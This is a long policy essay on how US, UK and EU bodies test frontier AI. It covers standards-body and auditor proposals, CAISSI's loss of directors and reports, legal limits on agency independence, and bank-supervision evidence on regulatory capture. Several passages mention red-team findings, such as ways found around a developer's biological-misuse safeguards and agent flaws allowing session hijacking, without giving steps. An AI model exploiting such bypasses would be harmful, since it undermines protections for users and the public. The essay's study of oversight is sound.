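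On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on this model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required before a company could deploy a model in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

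Two of the three critics know the government's side well, since Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The critics think the model could work but identify five problems.

The most familiar concern is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings lost the public's trust. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has, but those representatives can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore pay for the standards entirely with money from outside the industry. AI companies would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests.

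Their proposal would help, but an industry-funded body for frontier AI would face a further difficulty that FINRA does not. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so few of them provide much of its budget. If five developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, so a threat to withdraw would be serious. Nguyen and colleagues would require each company to commit money and model access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one.

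National security is a newer problem, because a test of an unreleased model might produce information that a foreign army would want, whereas a FINRA examination does not. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect those secrets, it could become an extension of them without the usual legal safeguards. But without their help, its testers might miss dangers that only people with classified knowledge would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues want a small group with security clearances to help improve the tests but not write them. They also want rules, set in advance, for which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

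The body would also need legitimacy abroad and at home. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body that American companies pay for. At home, many voters care about jobs and privacy as well as weapons. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups. That could increase trust in the body, but it might also make it slower and less focused on severe harm.

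Like a government agency, this body has trouble getting access and talent. Companies grant access one release at a time under confidentiality agreements, so testers see only what a company chooses to show them. Nguyen and colleagues want guaranteed access, including to internal models. They also want evaluation to become a stable profession, with scholarships and rules on conflicts of interest, so that people do not treat it as a step towards a job at a developer.

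Measurement may be the hardest problem, as it is for CAISSI. Because a company can change a model after it passes a test, Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify how the company monitors its models than certify a single version. They also want the body to state openly that its early findings are provisional.

Leicht reports that many observers now expect an industry body never to form or to be weak, partly because companies less concerned about safety would water down its rules. He still thinks such a body could host the embedded evaluators he proposes, with the industry agreeing on standards and choosing outsiders to audit against them.

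### Verifiers with a government licence

Independent verification organisations are private bodies that a government licenses to check companies. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have licensed them, while the companies would have written their own safety plans. Leicht notes that a few states, including California, have adopted this approach. Supporters hope that competition will lead verifiers to find better ways of checking AI systems, which a single agency or industry body might have less reason to look for.

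Licensed verifiers could also compete by being lenient if developers were free to choose among them. The government can put a careless verifier out of business by revoking its licence, a remedy it lacks with an ordinary auditor. But officials have to notice the carelessness first, and the July bill gave that job to an office without a budget.

The revised bill keeps the verification organisations but, as Hashim and colleagues pointed out, contains no binding federal safety standards. A verifier could confirm that a developer had kept its promises, but a developer that had promised very little might pass easily.

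### Auditors by the end of the year

The White House has chosen a looser arrangement for now. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord that included independent audits, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for hiring these auditors and creating in-house teams to oversee their models' safety, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

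| Arrangement | How the evaluator gets its role | What it checks against | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer hires it | No common standard; the developer's own control standards are due in January | Review by a board committee; no announced penalty |
| Embedded evaluator in Leicht's plan | The government asks the developer to admit it | The government's questions at first; possibly industry standards later | An official who can decide to intervene |
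| Standards body in Hassabis's plan | The industry funds it | Tests for cyber, biological and deceptive abilities | Eventually, no US deployment without taking part |
| Verification organisation in the FRONTIER Act | The government licenses it | Mostly the developer's own safety plan | The government's power to block dangerous models |

Professional auditors have noticed that the accord sets few rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut those who do the work properly. Both writers work in auditing and would benefit from rules that favoured established firms. Their concern is still justified, because a company under pressure to meet a deadline has little reason to choose the most demanding auditor.

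The order of the deadlines makes this worse. The companies have until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan notes that the companies' pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A developer could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day and deciding later what the auditor may see.

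## What the American, British and European AI bodies have shown so far

The government bodies that study advanced AI models have a public record, while the auditors whom developers are hiring in December 2026 have none in that role. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the European Commission set up its AI Office early in 2024. Their short histories offer the first direct evidence on whether a specialist agency can stay competent without politicians deciding what it may publish.

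| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision; no statute of its own | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | A Commission decision and the EU's AI Act |
| Powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
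| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in all, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Pay | Federal scales, mostly ending just under $200,000 | Technical posts advertised at £65,000 to £145,000 | Commission scales, mainly for contract staff |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | No routine test before release; legal right to evaluate models on the EU market |
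| What it publishes | Draft guidance and a few tests of Chinese models since June 2026 | Model evaluations, research and trend reports | Guidelines and a code of practice |

The British budget in the table is an estimate from two comparisons. ABC News puts it at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times $15 million. The higher CAISI figure includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan CAISI received from a federal technology fund. Relying on a loan for part of its running costs will make it hard for CAISI to promise staff long careers.

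### How CAISSI lost its directors and stopped reporting

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute survived when President Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on the day he returned to office. In June 2025 the government re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST, dropping "safety" from its name. In line with its new priorities, the White House then told it to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026.

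In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was out within four days. Mitchell (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, it is bad for recruitment, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer, and ruling out one company's former staff shrinks a pool that was already too small.

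Fall held the post for three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his departure on July 20, and the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his other job, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

Meanwhile, the public was learning less about the centre's work. On May 5 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, but two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal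 story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued in a letter to two White House officials that published results help outside researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had asked it to study.

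Some publications still appeared during the halt. In July the centre published a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. On November 24 the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives someone, for example in making a weapon. These publications are useful, but unlike the 2024 reports on Claude and o1, none includes government findings on an unreleased American model.

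"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House presented an executive order using that term at the end of September, along with the voluntary accord that the companies signed. By mid-October the centre had its third name, CAISSI.

### Moving closer to the president

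On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

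Critics fear that officials close to the president will alter or suppress findings that embarrass him or annoy the technology companies. Others told ABC News that the move could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

Events in June give some support to the argument for closeness, because they suggest that a good test has little effect if nobody who understands it is present when politicians decide. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a licence for the public distribution of Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). The centre, which was part of the same department, had apparently tested the model days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close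 to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

But a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross, both from the White House, to help manage the centre about six months before the October report. In that time the centre lost Fall and stopped publishing most of its findings, and its regular budget stayed at $10 million. The White House may not have caused all of this, but the flat budget gives little reason to hope that closer ties to the White House will bring the centre more money.

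UK AISI has continued to publish even though its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. So a testing body's closeness to the head of government probably matters less than whether its officials can release findings that their boss dislikes. In October, Trump named the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as his AI czar. Intelligence chiefs are used to keeping findings secret, and no law requires CAISSI to publish its findings.

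### Executive Order 14409

The order behind the pause in publication is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. Its drafting was contested. According to Horizon, the National Cyber Director's office reportedly wrote much of it, and Sacks reportedly delayed an earlier version.

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of developing a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set the ability level that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models have reached it, after consulting the White House and other agencies. Formally, CAISSI only advises, but the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with it on evaluations.

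A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it.

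All of this is voluntary and concerns only hacking. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but could help someone design a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out further gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the danger. The order also provides no new money, and the sensitive details it gathers in federal computer systems could attract thieves.

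Outsiders cannot check the criteria. The government finished the framework for the voluntary tests in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it was still unpublished on September 10. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

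Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Publishing the rules of the process, such as how long a review takes, who sees the results and how a company can dispute a decision, would create neither risk.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A developer considering volunteering a model must therefore consider that officials who see something alarming may use another law to block it. Some developers will still volunteer, because refusing could look worse. But the scheme is only weakly voluntary if the same government can close a company's product to the public whether or not the company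 takes part.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects mainly that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

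This would significantly improve technical quality but do less for independence. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and several of the proposed centres depend on that department's contracts. A laboratory might readily correct an error in a test but be reluctant to tell its main customer that the whole approach was wrong. CAISSI could provide a second opinion from outside the defence world if the White House let it.

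Liu's other proposal is easier to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable because a bank that gets it can fix its software weeks before a competitor does. Without published criteria, a company the government rejects cannot know whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections.

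### What UK AISI found and what changed afterwards

UK AISI has tested more and published more than CAISSI. The harder question is whether anyone acted differently as a result.

In spring 2026 the institute tested an early version of Mythos and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model solved 73 percent of expert-level "capture the flag" problems, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could finish any problem at that level. The institute also used a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

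The simulated network had nobody defending it, so these figures overstate what the model would achieve against an alert company. The test also does not seem to have caused Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, which the company attributed to its own assessment of the risks. The test's influence was modest but useful, in that it gave ministers and banks an estimate of the danger from someone other than the seller.

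The joint test of Kimi K3 had a clearer purpose, because the two institutes examined the model's hacking ability when Moonshot was about to publish its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Leading American models produced working attacks that took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access, and its safeguards did not prevent such attempts.

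Neither institute could force a Chinese company to act on this, and the model came out in late July. Khanna cited the finding when he asked Lutnick how the government would deal with the next Chinese release. The finding also gave defenders some warning about which networks were at risk.

The institutes have changed products most clearly by finding weaknesses that a developer wanted to fix. In September 2025 OpenAI said the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. It responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining the filters that catch dangerous requests. The American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This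 is OpenAI's own account, but the repairs were specific, and they show that a body without legal powers can make a product safer when the company agrees there is a problem.

In 2026, Transformer found a large gap between UK AISI and the American centre. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from the centre. This fits the difference in size between the two bodies, but it is weak evidence about skill, because developers choose what goes into those documents and the centre may have reported findings that it could not discuss in public. The centre's 2025 discoveries suggest that its staff could do the same kind of work.

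UK AISI also has influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their computers. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Its results can therefore reach officials who advise hospitals and banks, even though the institute cannot order a developer to change anything.

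The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal protection than CAISI. In February 2025 a minister changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its work, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister did not need an act of Parliament to do this. The institute kept its money and staff because ministers wanted it to.

### Hiring against the frontier developers

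Both institutes show that some experts will accept lower pay for public work. CAISI reportedly has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July. A small centre that relies on a few such people can lose much of its knowledge when one of them resigns.

The British institute has found it easier to build a large team. It adds an allowance to civil service pay for technical staff, so an advertised salary can reach £145,000. That is far more than most British officials earn, but much less than a frontier developer can offer. American federal scales reach a similar level in dollars, but many of the people CAISI wants to hire live in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and much of the pay comes as shares. The EU AI Office has tried to recruit technology specialists on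 contract-staff scales that the Commission uses for many other jobs.

Pay is also only part of what makes a job attractive, and by mid-2026 Congress could not have made research at CAISSI appealing just by doubling salaries. A researcher who took a pay cut to join in 2024 could expect to publish her findings and see developers respond. By mid-2026 she could publish less, the officials deciding about Mythos seemed to give her work little weight, and a new director had lost the post in four days.

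Horizon describes two other ways the government has tried to bring in experts. Tech Force, a programme that began in 2025, places technologists in federal offices for limited periods, and Executive Order 14409 directs the government's personnel agency to hire more cybersecurity specialists through it. A national security memorandum creates a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call in. Both should help in an emergency, such as the days after the announcement of Mythos, when several departments suddenly needed people who understood it. But like the tours of duty that OpenAI proposes, they can only supplement permanent staff.

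### The EU AI Office's new powers

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can make a developer cooperate. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to a general-purpose model if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

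If a developer seems to be breaking these rules, the Office can demand documents. It can also evaluate the model, alone or with outside experts, and request access to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

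The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. Four months is too little time to judge its enforcement. A company facing a fine has the right to see the Commission's preliminary findings and respond to them, and developers can afford lawyers who will use that right fully.

The Office has had more time to influence companies through its code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign that chapter agree to send the Office their safety plans and a report on each of their most capable models. Because of the law, some American developers must now write down and hand over information that neither institute could require. Meta declined to sign the code, which is voluntary,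 but it still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

It is less clear whether the Office has the technical skill to use this material. Most of its staff are not model testers, and a safety report can be wrong even if it is thorough and well written. UK AISI, by contrast, can often tell when a safeguard fails but cannot require anyone to fix it.

The Office is not independent of the Commission, which also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. EU treaties forbid the commissioners to take instructions from any government, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Neither rule protects a technical official who recommends a fine when the commissioners would rather avoid a quarrel with the United States.

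### What American law can still protect

Congress's standard way of shielding regulators from the president was to put a commission in charge and let the president remove commissioners only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without giving such a reason.

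The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and left similar protections against removal at dozens of agencies in doubt. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

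The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal, which the Research Service attributes to the central bank's distinct history. An AI agency created in 2027 could hardly claim a comparable history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, stresses that the ruling was narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

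The decision would therefore probably defeat an attempt to give protected commissioners the power to license or block AI models. The majority called writing binding rules for companies and taking them to court executive activities. The decision matters less for the bills now in Congress, which would put the new regulators in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can already dismiss.

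Congress could argue that a body that only tests models and publishes results is different, because it would not enforce the law against anyone and its director would therefore not exercise executive power. But the Court declined to define the limits of that power, and the argument could take years to settle. The justices also left open how far the president's power extends below agency heads, to junior officials and civil servants. That uncertainty matters to a researcher deciding whether to leave a private job for CAISSI.

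CAISI has no statute of its own, although a House committee voted in June to give it one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress could also use a statute to require the centre to publish its results within a set time, except for classified details, and to send the full version to congressional committees. The president could still dismiss the director, but an order to stop publishing would break the law. The statute would therefore protect the findings, which are what the public needs, better than it would protect the director.

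Senate confirmation would also help a little, because a president who had to win a vote on each new director would have a reason not to dismiss the previous one after four days. But it can delay appointments. CISA has gone without a Senate-confirmed director and is on its third acting one.

The Research Service mentions two further options for agencies led by several members. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to vote in favor, before the agency can act. Either rule could stop one party from controlling every decision. Both look dangerous for a body that might have to block a model within days, because a vacancy or a party-line vote could leave it unable to do so. They would suit the adoption of long-term standards better than emergencies.

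### Comparing three unlike agencies

UK AISI has about six times CAISI's funding, more staff and more visible results, but these records don't show how much of the difference in results is due to money. UK AISI also has ministers who want it to succeed and a place in government that other departments respect. Most of the developers it tests are foreign, so a critical report is less likely to hurt a company that its own ministers are trying to promote. Any of these advantages could explain part of the difference, and two institutes are too few to separate their effects. The EU AI Office has strong powers but a short record, so it doesn't help show what legal powers contribute.

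Changes within one agency are more informative. CAISI stopped reporting on its model tests in June 2026, although its regular budget had not collapsed and testing continued. A month later it published a capable joint test with its British counterpart. The reported order from administration officials can explain the pause more easily than a lack of money or skill can. This is fairly strong evidence that an agency without a statute can be kept from reporting publicly while it is still able to do the work. It does not show that a statute would have prevented the pause, because none of the three bodies has both a legal duty to publish its tests and a government that wants them kept quiet.

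## Whether supervisors who work close to companies learn more or become lenient

Pressure from politicians suppressed CAISSI's test reports. An official who works beside a developer's engineers faces pressure from the company. No American or European agency has kept a permanent team inside a frontier developer, so the evidence comes from older industries. Banking offers the most, because American regulators watch some banks more closely than others and economists have compared the results. Nuclear power and aviation each provide a failure that investigators have examined in detail.

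### Money, status and a shared outlook

James Kwak, an American law professor, distinguishes two ways an industry can win over its regulators. Material capture works through self-interest. For example, an examiner may hope for a job at the bank she examines, or an agency may depend on the fees that banks pay. Cultural capture can happen without any reward because, as Kwak (2014) explains in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, officials lean towards people they regard as their own kind, look up to or see often.

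He gives an example from 2010, when staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large financial company. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the company's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak also draws on laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, and the others then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random. In another, trainee Swiss officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. These experiments make cultural capture plausible, but strangers playing for small sums are in a very different position from an examiner deciding whether to downgrade a bank. Kwak doesn't claim to have proved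 the link. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that a regulator's decision always has several possible causes.

Close supervision is vulnerable to both kinds of capture because it gives officials so much discretion. A supervisor can be lenient without breaking any rule, by leaving a question unasked, accepting a promise to fix something next quarter, or turning an order into a suggestion. Confidentiality then hides what she did. The Federal Reserve discloses its formal enforcement actions against banks, but not the informal demands that it makes far more often. If an examiner went easy on a bank and joined it a year later, an outsider could see the new job but not the favour. An outsider would also have no way to see that an examiner had come to trust a bank's managers too much.

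### Banks that supervisors watched more closely

It is hard to tell whether supervision makes banks safer. Supervisors spend most of their time at banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison would make their attention look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) gets around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, which have not changed since 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank group in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A mid-sized group can therefore be one of the most important in its district, while a group of similar size ranks far lower in another.

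Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top few groups in each district received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. The economists then matched each of 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked groups between 1991 and 2014 with two similar groups in other districts.

The groups that supervisors watched more closely had roughly 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and steadier earnings. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility, which reduced the risk of failure about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The more closely watched groups were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Most of the benefit appeared in downturns, when failures do the most damage.

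This is good evidence that supervisory attention helps, though some of the differences are only marginally significant and a leading position in a district might make a bank safer for other reasons. The matching excluded the very largest groups because no other district had anything comparable, so no top-ranked group in the comparison had more than $100 billion in assets. The study therefore can't show whether attention helps at the largest groups, which have their own permanent teams of supervisors and most resemble frontier developers. It also measures how many hours supervisors spent, not where they sat.

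*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) examines the distance between banks and their supervisors at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks through more than 60 local offices. The researchers used the agency's old telephone directories to work out when offices had opened and closed between 1984 and 2014, as they explain in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so a closure had little to do with the condition of the banks that the small office supervised.

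Their strictest test used about 280,000 quarterly observations to compare banks that had lost their local office with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time. The affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by a further 3.7 percent, which would take a ratio of 10 percent down to about 9.6. They raised dividends by 10 percent more than the other banks, and more of them failed two to three years later. When an office opened, nearby banks did the opposite. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no change when an office closed. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, likewise found that banks took more risk after closures and suffered larger losses in the 2008–09 crisis.

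Gopalan and colleagues conclude that moving supervisors away from banks to prevent capture can do harm. That is a fair reading of their results, which are a strong argument against supervising companies entirely from Washington. But "near" in their study means an office within easy driving distance, so the results are much weaker evidence on whether an official should have a desk in the company's building.

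### The same bank under two examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from a 1994 US law that let state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Because they followed a set schedule, the state examiners did not get healthier banks than the federal examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the scores that both groups gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The scores run from 1, the best, to 5.

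Federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest on management quality, which fits the worry about discretion because that part of the score depends most on the examiner's judgement.

States whose examiners were more lenient had more bank failures, and their failed banks cost more to clean up, which suggests that the problem wasn't just federal examiners being too harsh. State examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where the state had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were trading leniency for jobs in banking. State officials seem to have cared about what a tough decision would do to their local economy, an interest they shared with the banks.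 This is neither bribery nor quite what Kwak means by cultural capture.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to measure the effects of strict supervision in the 2008 crisis. Some of their 3,610 banks happened to be due for a federal examination just as the crisis began. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.4 percent. Under stricter supervision, banks that failed did so about 430 days sooner, and they cost the public deposit insurance fund less by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 22 percent. The estimate of savings rests on only 116 failures and is barely statistically significant. Part of the estimated savings may also arise because strict examiners closed some banks that were in better shape.

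Strict supervision also slowed lending, which grew by almost 6 percentage points less at the strictly supervised banks between 2008 and 2013. An AI supervisor who delayed a model would similarly harm people who could have used it, so a lenient decision is not always the result of regulatory capture.

Correia and colleagues also tested how well examiners' scores predicted bank failures. The scores were very good at predicting which banks would fail within a year, though this is less impressive than it looks because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes. Four to five years ahead, ordinary figures from the banks' accounts were better predictors, especially how fast a bank was expanding its lending. This suggests that working close to companies may not reveal dangers that build slowly. An AI agency should therefore also track simple numbers, such as how many AI agents a company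 runs internally without human review, even if its embedded officials report that all is well.

### What the New York Fed's examiners did with what they knew

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks. In the late spring of 2009, its president, Bill Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later told the Senate that the New York Fed had promised him access to its staff on condition that the results stayed secret.

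After dozens of interviews, Beim concluded that the New York Fed's own culture was the main obstacle to good supervision. Common Dreams (2014) reports that examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who weakened each examiner's findings by pushing them into a consensus. According to Bloomberg News, Beim's study also found "excessive deference" to the banks. Examiners based inside the banks relied on good relations to do their jobs and often thought avoiding confrontation would help.

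Beim's interviews are weaker evidence than the rotation studies, because he interviewed people at only one institution after a disaster, people who have failed look for explanations, and he had no comparison group. But he identified a problem that the statistics cannot show, which is that examiners may learn a great deal and still achieve little if their managers tone down their findings. Putting more people inside the banks would not have fixed this problem.

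Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up, and encouraging them to do so. It is not clear that this worked. Carmen Segarra, an examiner who joined the New York Fed in 2011, secretly recorded meetings about Goldman Sachs. She said the New York Fed later fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman, which the Fed denied. The opening statement at a November 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) described "troubling reports" that little had changed.

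In 2019 Congress's auditor, GAO, examined the same danger at the OCC in *Large Bank Supervision: OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture*. GAO found that the OCC had sensible policies against capture but weaknesses in how it documented supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. GAO was assessing a risk and did not show that any bank had captured its examiners. Records are still important, because if an examiner writes down her conclusion before her managers meet the bank, a reviewer can see whether it changed afterwards and ask why.

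### Jobs on the other side

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tests the common assumption that the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they oversee, rewards leniency. It uses a large collection of public CVs to trace when American bank regulators changed jobs. If banks hire examiners to reward leniency, more examiners should leave for banks in places and periods of weak enforcement. If banks hire them for their knowledge of the rules, hiring should rise when enforcement is heavy and that knowledge is most valuable.

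They found more movement in both directions when enforcement was heavy, which fits the explanation based on skill. This agrees with the rotation study, but the two results are not fully independent because all three economists worked on both. The result is also an average, so it could miss a few corrupt deals at important banks. Paying officials for skill also creates a bad incentive, because an official whose market value depends on knowing complicated rules has a reason to keep them complicated.

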